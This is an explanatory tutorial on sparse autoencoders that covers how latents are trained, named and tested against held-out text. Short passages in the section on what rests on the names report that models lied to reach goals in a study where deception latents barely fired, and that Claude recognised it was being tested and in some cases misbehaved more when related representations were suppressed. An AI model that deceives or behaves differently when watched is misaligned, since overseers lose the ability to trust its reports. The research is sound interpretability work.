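# Naming and validating sparse autoencoder features

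## What a sparse autoencoder latent is and what naming it claims

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called latents, that a person can examine one at a time. A sparse autoencoder may have a few thousand latents or tens of millions, and after training each has an index number but no name. To find out what activates latent 31,164,353, someone has to collect text on which its value is above zero, guess what the passages have in common, and check the guess. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it.

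Two early demonstrations came from Anthropic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a very weak one-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. It reported latents for the Golden Gate Bridge (number 31,164,353), errors in computer code and, with much caution, lying and deception.

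### From text to vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using the tokens that came before. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token that might come next. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a researcher picks one layer and records each token's vector at that layer, called the activation vector. A sentence of twenty tokens gives twenty activation vectors per layer, and the autoencoder handles each one separately.

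The individual numbers in such a vector are usually hard to interpret on their own. In some parts of a model, each number is the output of one neuron, and a neuron usually doesn't respond to only one kind of thing. Bricken's team found a neuron in their one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image model, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Its value alone isn't enough to identify which of them is present.

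The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each property its own combination of neurons, a direction in the space of activation vectors. The directions overlap a little, but only a few properties are present at any one token, so the interference stays tolerable. Bricken and colleagues also argue that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and receives four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must otherwise split its probability evenly among the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln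 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, so training will tend to produce it.

Either way, single neurons are the wrong place to look, and the question becomes which other directions to look along.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder learns those directions from data. It rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. In the formulation of Templeton and colleagues, with lighter notation, the first step (the encoder) is

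$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, a list of $D$ numbers, and $i$ runs over the latents from 1 to $F$. The encoder weights $w_i$ are another list of $D$ numbers, learned in training, and the dot product $w_i \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ points along them. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its output $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ at that token. The latent fires when its activation is above zero, and the learned bias $b_i$ sets how high the dot product must be for it to fire. $F$ is normally much larger than $D$. For example, the dictionary that Bricken's team studied most closely has 4,096 latents for 512 neurons.

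The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each latent has a decoder direction $d_i$, a learned vector of $D$ numbers, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a learned constant vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to lower the loss

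$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over the training vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the total of the activations, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. Without that length factor the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by shrinking every activation and stretching every direction to match. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If it is too high the copy loses information, and if it is too low so many latents fire at once that the list is no easier to read than the vector was. (Some later designs drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of latents per token.)

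As a toy example, suppose the activation vector is $x = (1.9,\ 3.0,\ 0.7)$ and the autoencoder has five latents, no decoder constant, and $\lambda = 0.1$. For simplicity, each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with $x$ | Bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.90 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 3.00 | −3.20 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.70 | −1.00 | 0 |
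| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.54 | −0.54 | 3.0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.36 | −1.36 | 1.0 |

Only latents 4 and 5 fire. The decoder adds $3.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ to $1.0 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and gets $(1.8,\ 3.0,\ 0.8)$, which differs from the original by 0.1 in two coordinates. The squared error is 0.02, the penalty is $0.1 \times 4.0 = 0.40$, and the loss is 0.42. Latents 1, 2 and 3 could have rebuilt the vector exactly, with activations of 1.9, 3.0 and 0.7, but the loss would have been higher, at 0.56, all of it from the penalty.

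Templeton's team trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activation vectors. Up to 35 percent of the variance therefore belongs to no latent, so naming latents cannot describe it. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 percent of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

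### Training supplies no meanings

Nothing in the loss refers to bridges, Arabic or deception. Latent 4 in the toy case exists because it helps rebuild vectors at a low loss, and its direction and activations would be the same whatever people called it. Shu and colleagues note that there are no ground-truth labels for grading a sparse autoencoder. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, add that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary of directions is the right one, since quite different dictionaries can rebuild the same vectors. Researchers can compare the learned directions with the ones that generated the data only when the data is synthetic, so interpretations of latents from a real language model need their own tests.

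The autoencoder is trained on the model's activation vectors and never on the model's output, so a latent could in principle reflect some regularity of the training text that the model does not use. But, as Bricken's team point out, this also makes a latent's effect on the output fresh evidence, since the autoencoder was not trained to fit it.

A latent is a numbered unit of the autoencoder. A feature is the property or variable in the language model that the latent supposedly tracks. Most of the literature calls both "features", which makes it easy to slide from "this unit exists" to "the model represents this concept". One feature can correspond to several latents or to none. Templeton's team found one "San Francisco" latent in their smallest autoencoder, two in the middle one and eleven finer-grained ones in the largest, although the language model was the same. They also confirmed that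 Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet they found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in the largest autoencoder. So the absence of a latent, or its failure to activate on some text, is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

Latents are still an improvement on neurons. In a random sample from the 1-million-latent autoencoder, 82 percent of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Claude 3 Opus also wrote explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations on text kept back for testing. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents, but this compares averages and doesn't show whether any particular latent's name is accurate.

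### Four claims in one name

Bricken's team gave the name "Arabic script" to a latent in their one-layer model. A reader who comes across a name like that in a list may take it to mean any of these:

- The latent fires on Arabic script: where there is such text, the latent is on.
- It fires on Arabic script and on little else.
- Raising its activation makes the model produce Arabic script.
- The model uses the latent to compute something, such as its prediction of the next character in an Arabic word.

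These are separate claims, and this latent illustrates them well because the team tested them all. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires, so the latent responds to little else, at least compared with a neuron. That share is 25 percent where the latent barely fires and 98 percent where its activation is above 5. The latent does not fire on all Arabic script, however. It stayed at zero on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent fired in exactly those places. Forcing the activation to its highest observed value changed how the model continued a list of numbers, in the way the name suggests. Setting it to zero on real Arabic text made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, which is evidence that the model was relying on the latent.

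That model had only one layer, though, and a computer can check for Arabic script character by character. Neither advantage applies to Claude 3 Sonnet. For the latents they examined most closely, Templeton and colleagues tried to establish only two claims: that the concept is reliably present when the latent fires, and that changing the latent produces relevant behavior. To test the first, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 firing examples per latent matched the proposed name. Such examples can't reveal texts about the Golden Gate Bridge on which the Golden Gate Bridge latent fails to fire. Templeton and colleagues say they had more trouble measuring this because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check, they show that the latent fires strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. To test the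 second claim, they clamped the latent to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

Editing a model's state along a latent's direction can change the output even if the model does not use that latent in its ordinary computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example, which illustrates an earlier published argument. A model's internal state has three numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. On input A the state is (2, 0, 1), and on input B it is (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is zero on both inputs, so the difference in outputs comes entirely from the third. If a researcher copies the part of A's state that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B's state, B's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output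 becomes 1, the same as A's. The edit appears to succeed completely, but it changes the output through the second number and leaves the third, which the unedited model relies on, at zero.

Switching off a latent can also lead to the opposite mistake, concluding that the model doesn't use the latent when it normally does. If the model has two routes to the same answer, switching off a latent on one of them may change nothing.

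### Precision, recall and balanced accuracy

Researchers test a name by treating it as a prediction of when the latent will fire. The description "Arabic script" predicts that the latent will fire on Arabic tokens and not on others. Precision and recall measure the two ways this prediction can be wrong. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and it falls when the latent doesn't fire on text that fits the description. Recall is the share of real firings that the description predicts, and it falls when the latent fires on something the description leaves out. Saying that the latent fires on X therefore claims high precision, and saying that it fires on little else claims high recall.

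The original papers use different terms for the same quantities, which can confuse readers who compare them. Bricken's team treat the latent as a detector of Arabic script and measure its specificity and sensitivity. Their specificity, the 81 percent above, is the recall of the description, and their sensitivity is its precision.

Suppose a test has 10,000 tokens and the latent fires on 100 of them. The description predicts 120 firings, of which 80 are correct. Precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80. Plain accuracy is useless here, because a description that never predicted a firing would be right on 9,900 tokens and score 0.99. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on tokens where the latent fires (0.80) and the accuracy on tokens where it doesn't (9,860/9,900, or 0.996). That gives 0.90, whereas the description that never predicts a firing gets 0.5,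 the same as guessing. But when firings are rare, balanced accuracy can be high even if many of the predicted firings are false, as a third of them are here.

### Grades of evidence

How much testing a name needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues presents this as a grid, paraphrased here. A hard negative is a text that closely resembles the firing examples but does not make the latent fire.

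| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the latent | Selected texts on which the latent fires | Correct predictions on unseen texts, both firing and non-firing | Tests with hard negatives and counterexamples; the description separates the latent from similar ones |
| The latent predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Prediction on held-out data, against a relevant baseline | Tests of generalization and calibration; equal supervision for the rival methods; checks for confounding and leaked data |
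| The latent has a role in the mechanism | It fires together with other latents, or behavior changes without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Controlled changes to the meaning of the input; controls for reconstruction error; tests of other pathways |
| The latent gives control over a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with effects on other abilities assessed | Matched baselines for choosing latents and for control; tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

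The two claims about firing both fall under the top row. The claim that raising the latent produces Y belongs mostly with task control, and the claim that the model uses it to compute Z with mechanism. The surveyors assigned the grades by judgment, not experiment. Each grade applies to a claim in a given setting, so a single paper can have strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for the next. The table counts a successful edit with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence of mechanism, which seems right given the three-number example. As the top left cell shows, a label that a person or a language model wrote after reading the strongest firing examples, and that nobody has tested on new text, is weak evidence even for the most modest claim it could express.

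### What rests on the names

Several kinds of work depend on latents being named correctly. Circuit studies trace how latents affect one another on the way to an output, and they use the latents' names to explain the resulting diagram. People who steer a model by raising or lowering latents often choose which ones to change by their labels. Developers also use named internal representations to audit a model before release, and they can misread the results if the names are wrong. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that representations of "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger over training. Suppressing them made the model mention less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases made it misbehave more. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* describes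 a later audit in similar terms, with "concealment" among the signals.

The clearest recent example of a conclusion that depends on labels is in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, by Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025). They prompted Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to attend to its own attention, and then asked whether it was conscious. Meanwhile, they suppressed or amplified random groups of two to four latents with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". The model said it was conscious in 96 percent of 50 trials when the latents were suppressed, and in 16 percent when they were amplified. They reason that if the claims of consciousness were roleplay, amplifying roleplay should have produced more of them. "Taken at face value", they write, the result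 implies that the models may be roleplaying their denials.

The percentages are measurements that don't depend on what the latents are called, but the inference about roleplay does. If these latents respond mainly to text in which an assistant talks about, or hides, being an AI, suppressing them might remove the stock disclaimer about machine consciousness, and the 96 percent would have little to do with honesty. Berg and colleagues test the broader possibility that suppression loosens the model's safety training in general, and report little or no systematic change on violent, toxic, sexual, political or self-harm prompts. That is evidence against a general loosening but not against an effect confined to talk about being an AI, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out partial interference with the training.

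They also tested the label itself on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This supports the label, since it comes from a different task, but the support is limited. The comparison is between two altered models, and amplification that merely damaged the model's answers would produce a gap in the same direction. The test also measures whether the model repeats misconceptions, which isn't the same as deceiving anyone.

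A study from the month before gives more reason for doubt. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025) put models in situations where lying helped them reach a goal, and used autoencoders for Llama and Gemma models to examine some of them. Latents automatically labeled "deception" rarely fired while the models lied, and steering more than 100 deception-related latents failed to prevent the lying. The result shows how a label can be accurate for one purpose and useless for another. A latent may fire reliably on stories about liars and stay at zero while the model tells a lie, and "deception" would still be a natural label for it. Templeton's team had warned in 2024 that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the result doesn't show that the latents in the consciousness experiment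 had the wrong names.

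## Collecting activations and checking that there is a pattern to name

The text used to collect activations limits which names a latent can be given. An explainer (the person or language model that writes the description) that reads only ordinary web pages will describe what the latent does on those pages, which contain many stories about liars but very few transcripts of a language model lying. This may be part of the reason a label such as "deception" can be accurate for stories about liars but not for cases where a model is lying.

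### From a corpus to a list of firings

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source pipeline for this work from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran language models, including Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, in windows of 256 tokens. The pipeline stores only the non-zero latent activations at each token. If about 50 latents fire at a typical token, this gives about 500 million entries, whereas a full table for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents would have 1.3 trillion. Sorting the entries by latent number groups each latent's activations together.

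On those figures the average latent fires about 3,800 times. Many fire far less often, and how many depends on the text:

| Latents in the Gemma 2 9B autoencoder | Corpus | Window (tokens) | Fire fewer than 200 times | Never fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | – | 5% |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | about 10% | – |

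Two hundred firings in 10 million tokens, or one in 50,000, may be too few to name and test a latent. Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 40 firing examples per latent and tested each description on another 100, so their procedure needs about 140 separate passages per latent. A latent often fires on several neighboring tokens, so 200 firings may come from far fewer than 200 passages.

A latent below the threshold isn't necessarily dead. The Pile resembles the autoencoder's training data more closely than RedPajama-v2 does, and nearly all of the silent latents fired on it. Many also fired when the windows were longer, presumably because some latents respond to things that build up over a long text. It makes sense to try more or different text before giving up on a rare latent. For latents that fired often enough, the corpus made little difference to how well descriptions could tell firing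 passages from others. Median accuracy was 0.74 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 on the Pile, compared with 0.51 for a random description.

The autoencoder's training data is a good place to find examples. But if someone plans to use the name to monitor chatbot conversations, they should collect activations on those too.

### Splitting the examples before anyone reads them

If the explainer is given every example, none are left to test the description on. It is safest to split the examples into a writing set and a test set as soon as the activations are saved, and to split the texts on which the latent doesn't fire in the same way. If the explainer will revise the description after seeing its mistakes, those mistakes have to come from a third set, since otherwise the description is gradually fitted to the test examples.

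Splitting the examples by document is better than splitting them by passage. Two passages from one article can share a name or phrase, and a description based only on that name or phrase will then do well on the "unseen" half. Web text also contains repeated material, such as cookie notices, license terms and syndicated news, so duplicates have to be removed before the split.

The pipeline in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) masks each latent's strongest activations and discards the latent if no activation above one millionth remains, because such a latent can't supply separate examples for writing and testing an explanation. The experiment needed 100 latents per group, so it had to start with more. The rule is sensible, but it removes the rarest latents, so an average score over the remaining latents is a poor guide to the whole autoencoder unless the number discarded is reported with it.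 Using separate examples also doesn't guarantee a fair test. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the way existing pipelines crop and mark test items can reveal the answers.

### Strongest, spread out or random

A latent that fires thousands of times produces far more examples than an explainer can use, so researchers have to choose a sample. The obvious choice is the strongest firings, which usually look the most alike. Researchers can also sort the firings by strength, split them into ten equal groups (deciles) and take a few from each, or draw at random from all the firings.

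Descriptions based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow. When Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer the top activations of one Gemma latent, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When they gave it examples from the whole activation range, its description also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television series. The narrow description had an accuracy of 0.74 at recognizing passages where the latent fired, and the wider one had 0.93. The latent apparently responds to the letters "buff" at least as much as to the concept of a buffer.

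Examples from the whole range can cause the opposite error, an explanation that is too broad. For another latent, the explainer used such examples to produce a description of tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which fits almost any English sentence. This explanation scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The explanation based on the same latent's strongest examples was "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved", with a mention of leftovers, and it scored 0.89.

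Each decile holds a tenth of the firings, so a random sample has the same make-up on average as a sample drawn equally from each decile, and both methods risk a vague description. They differ when the sample is small. Ten random examples have a 35 percent chance of including none from the top decile ($0.9^{10}$), and forty have a 1.5 percent chance. A small random sample can therefore lead to a description that reflects which examples happened to be drawn.

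Over a test set of more than 500 latents, the median accuracy was 0.74 for random and decile sampling and 0.72 for the strongest examples. This gap is small compared with the 0.35 that a single latent can gain or lose depending on the method, as the food latent did. The gap also depends on the test. The researchers took their test passages evenly from all ten deciles, and a test on the strongest firings alone would not have exposed the narrow descriptions. In an earlier blog post about the pipeline, EleutherAI (2024) found the same advantage for whole-range examples on GPT-2 latents and said that matching the examples used to write descriptions to those used to test them should raise scores.

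No sampling method is right for every latent. One workable approach is to write one description from the strongest examples and another from the full activation range, score both on held-out text from every decile, and say in the description which activation levels it covers.

### The BERT illusion

Researchers knew that a neuron's strongest examples could mislead them before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to large language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that an individual neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can seem to stand for one simple concept when its activations encode something far more complex. Chen, citing the study, notes that the explanation that seems to fit depends on the text in which researchers look for the strongest activations. Anyone who uses only one corpus may therefore name a neuron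 confidently and have no reason to doubt the name.

For example, suppose a unit has a value of about 10 on song titles, 9 on legal notices and 8 on questions about medicine. In an encyclopedia that contains all three, the unit's top ten examples are all song titles. In a collection of contracts with no song titles, the top ten are legal notices. On a medical forum, the unit looks like a detector of medical questions. Each list of examples is coherent, even though the unit is the same in all three cases.

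Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to this narrowness of ordinary corpora and partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. If sentences with similar meanings lie close together in that space, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will be neighbors, and they will resemble one another whether or not the direction represents anything in the model. The illusion affects combinations of neurons as well as single ones, which matters here because a latent is also a direction. They advise examining a unit on several datasets before naming it.

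Sparse autoencoders still have this problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) wrote and scored descriptions for about 250 latents in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying the corpus and the random draw of examples. On Pythia, the average accuracy-type score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, but the scores of individual latents varied a great deal. Stable differences between latents accounted for only 15 percent of the variance when the corpus changed and 18 percent when only the draw changed (41 and 7 percent for Apertus). With another scoring method, the ten best latents on the Pile and the ten best on C4, a second collection of web text, overlapped less than expected by chance, which was already less than one shared latent.

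A low score on a new corpus can be legitimate, since a latent for computer code will rarely activate on Wikipedia. But differences in content like this can't explain why scores change between two collections of general web text, or between two samples from the same collection. The study used samples of 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, about a thirtieth of the text that Paulo and colleagues used, and larger samples might give more stable results. Still, one sample from one corpus is too little evidence for choosing which latents to trust.

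### Finding the intruder

If two samples lead to different names, one of the names may be bad, or the latent may have no pattern to name. A low description score doesn't distinguish these cases, because it depends on the explainer as well as on the latent.

Some latents are easy to screen out first. EleutherAI looked for latents that respond to a token's position in the context window, whatever the token is. These make up less than 0.1 percent of any GPT-2 layer. Its researchers also looked for latents whose top 80 percent of activations fell on at most 20 different tokens. They put each of those tokens among 19 random ones, and if the latent still fired on most of the resulting strings, the surrounding text evidently didn't matter. Such latents are common in early layers, and a list of tokens describes them better than a sentence about meaning.

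In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) propose a way to test a latent's interpretability without describing it. An evaluator sees five passages of 32 tokens each. The latent fires in four of them, all from the same decile of activation strength, and the evaluator has to find the intruder, which activates other latents but not this one. Highlighting shows where the latent fires in the four genuine passages. The intruder has about as many highlighted tokens, placed at random, so the amount of highlighting doesn't give it away. Random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

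Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from a very small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the time when the passages came from the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its ranking of the latents correlated at 0.83 with the human ranking (1 would mean the same order). The people usually scored higher than Claude, so there was no sign that the language model was using patterns too convoluted for a person to see. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker evaluator, found only 27 percent of the intruders, and a researcher relying on it would have dismissed many good latents.

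The human data in this comparison are limited. The evaluators were the paper's authors, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent on average. At 15 sets, a score of 64 percent has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Two people agreed well (0.87), but they were compared on only 40 latents, with three to five sets each.

A high score also doesn't prove that a latent has a single meaning. Suppose a latent fires equally often on two unrelated things, A and B. There is a 1/8 chance that all four genuine passages are of one kind, which makes the intruder easy to identify. There is a 3/8 chance of two A's and two B's, in which case the intruder is the only passage that matches no other. In the remaining half of cases, the split is three to one, and the evaluator has to guess between the intruder and the one genuine passage that doesn't match the other three. A perfect evaluator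 would therefore score 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 75 percent, even though no single description fits the latent.

The pass mark is a matter of judgment. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the test to a model that predicts protein structure, with 24 to 54 trials per latent, and counts a latent as interpretable if accuracy is at least 0.5. Under a looser criterion, accuracy significantly better than chance at the 5 percent level, 61 of the 141 latents would pass. With the median of 42 trials, a latent needs only 14 correct answers to meet the looser criterion, and up to seven latents could pass by luck if none of the 141 had a pattern. The stricter mark seems better for deciding which latents to name.

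Paulo and Belrose also changed the test so that the latent fires in all five passages, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a latent only registered whether one thing is present, the evaluator would have to guess. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak firing among the strongest ones 51 percent of the time. When most of the passages were weak firings, it never did noticeably better than chance, and it found a strong intruder only about 13 percent of the time. A plausible explanation is that strong firings share a theme and weak ones often don't, so nothing looks out of place among the weak ones. A name that fits the top decile may therefore be wrong for most of the tokens on which the latent fires.

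Their second method is cheaper. A small embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and a new passage $q$ gets the value

$$s(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q, e_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q, e_i^{-})$$

where the $e_i^{+}$ are passages on which the latent fires, the $e_i^{-}$ are passages on which it doesn't, and cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The latent's score is the probability that a firing passage gets a higher value than a non-firing one. An off-the-shelf embedding model agreed poorly with the human intruder scores, at 0.42. After fine-tuning, the agreement rose to 0.78, about the same as for a language model taking the intruder test. But Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned on latents that already had good description scores, so this method is less independent of descriptions than it looks.

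### When to leave a latent unnamed

A latent can keep its number, with a note of what went wrong. It should stay unnamed, at least for now, if:

- It fires too rarely to fill separate writing and testing sets, even on a larger sample or a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data.
- Its examples suggest different themes on different corpora, or on two draws from the same corpus, and no wider description covers them all.
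- A capable evaluator finds the intruder less than half the time over a few dozen trials. If the evaluator is a small model, a stronger one should try first.
- The evaluator succeeds only on the strongest firings. A name is still possible here, but it has to say that it applies only above a certain activation.
- The examples fall into two or more unrelated groups. Each group may deserve its own description, but one name for the latent would hide the others.
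- The firing passages have nothing in common, but raising the latent makes certain words more likely. EleutherAI found one that fires on assorted function words and punctuation and promotes "she" and "her". It has no name as a detector of anything in the input, and any name it gets has to come from its effect on the output.

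## Writing a description that makes testable predictions

If a latent fires often enough and its examples have something in common, someone can try to describe what they share. In most pipelines, a language model writes the first description, which is a guess based on a few dozen passages. Its value depends on what it implies about when the latent fires on other text.

### What the explainer reads

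Paulo and colleagues use Llama 3.1 70B as their explainer. They give it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with double angle brackets around the tokens on which the latent fires and a list of their activations after each passage. They ask it for one short description of the pattern, and tell it not to focus on listing the marked words or offer several possible descriptions. It needn't mention uninformative examples. Describing a million latents this way would cost about $200.

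The prompt includes a few solved examples. In one, the latent fires on parts of "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "more than meets the eye", and the answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

Small changes to this setup make little difference. With 10 passages instead of 40, median accuracy at recognizing firing passages fell from 0.74 to 0.71, while 60 passages gave 0.73. Leaving out the activations lowered accuracy by 0.01, as did asking the explainer to reason step by step. Using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the explainer gave 0.70, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 0.75. Descriptions written by a human gave 0.74, though for only 100 latents.

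If a person does no better than a language model, the limit may lie partly in the examples. All 40 passages contain firings, so the explainer never sees a similar passage on which the latent stays at zero. Bricken and colleagues gave their explainer, Claude 2, a more varied set of 49:

- 10 passages with the strongest firings
- 24 from twelve weaker bands of activation
- 5 random passages
- 10 in which the tokens that activate the latent most strongly appear in other contexts

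The last ten passages, where the latent stays at zero, are especially useful. Suppose a latent fires on "the" only in text about machine learning. Passages where it fires can't show the explainer whether the subject matters as well as the word. Ten passages that contain "the" in text on other subjects, where the latent doesn't fire, show that it does.

An explainer can also work from the words that a latent makes more likely in the output, or from no examples at all. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a latent's decoder direction into a language model's internal state and fine-tune the model's later layers to describe that direction. They argue that descriptions based on observed behavior are superficial and that collecting the evidence takes a lot of resources. The trained model can describe latents it wasn't trained on, including some from separately trained autoencoders.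 Its descriptions can still be wrong, so they need the same tests as any others.

### Descriptions that exclude almost nothing

Paulo and colleagues took one sentence of web text and printed the descriptions of some randomly chosen latents that fire on it. Six of these descriptions appear below, shortened, each with two accuracy scores. One score measures how well a scorer recognizes passages on which the latent fires, and the other how well it recognizes correctly marked tokens.

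| Description | Scores |
|---|---|
| Feminine singular pronouns and nouns that indicate a female presence | 0.95, 0.88 |
| A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue | 0.90, 0.82 |
| Adjectives for a person's expertise or proficiency | 0.88, 0.83 |
| Various nouns for sports, social groups and objects, often related to identity, community or competition | 0.70, 0.57 |
| Proper and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas or concepts | 0.68, 0.56 |
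| Verbs of necessity, ability, preparedness or opportunity, often in a context of action or progress | 0.63, 0.59 |

The description of feminine pronouns and nouns excludes nearly all words, but the one about proper and common nouns excludes hardly any noun, since it is hard to think of one that doesn't refer to a person, place, idea or concept. If nouns make up a fifth of all tokens, that description predicts about 2 million firings in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires at this autoencoder's average rate would fire about 3,800 times in that sample, so at least 99.8 percent of the predicted firings would be false.

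Words such as "often" and "various" make a description harder to test. If a latent is described as "often" relating to competition, a firing on text unrelated to competition doesn't count against the description.

Short labels can be unclear too. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent in many autoencoders, labels one latent in Google's Gemma 3 27B "Arabic names and words". A small language model wrote the label, and the page is marked "No Scores". The label leaves open whether the latent should fire on "Ahmed" in an English newspaper or only on the name in Arabic letters. Testing the latent on a few English sentences that contain Arabic names would show which reading is right. Neuronpedia labels a latent in an earlier layer of the same model "arabic script and symbols", which is clearer because it implies that the latent should not fire on "Ahmed" in Latin letters.

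### Why a description has to be able to fail

The answer in the prompt fits the three idioms, but so do other descriptions. The latent might fire on idioms in any mood, on any fixed phrase of several words, or on colorful expressions that mention everyday things such as cows and eyes. More cheerful idioms about animals would fit all of these descriptions, so telling them apart requires examples for which they predict different results. If the latent fires on "kicked the bucket" in a sad story, the idiom doesn't have to be positive. If it also fires on "in accordance with", it responds to fixed phrases in general.

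An explainer nearly always produces a description, whether or not there is a pattern. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in automated interpretation, notes that explainers are prone to writing explanations that don't match what the latent does. Paulo and colleagues also had their explainer describe latents from an untrained autoencoder with random weights. The median accuracy of these descriptions was 0.54, compared with 0.51 for a description picked at random. A description's fit to the examples it came from is therefore very weak evidence that it is correct. The description needs to make a claim about unseen cases that could turn out to be false.

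In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply work on this problem from the philosophy of science to neural networks. They consider an explanation in mechanistic interpretability valid only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it makes testable predictions. Other properties, which they call explanatory virtues, help to choose between valid explanations.

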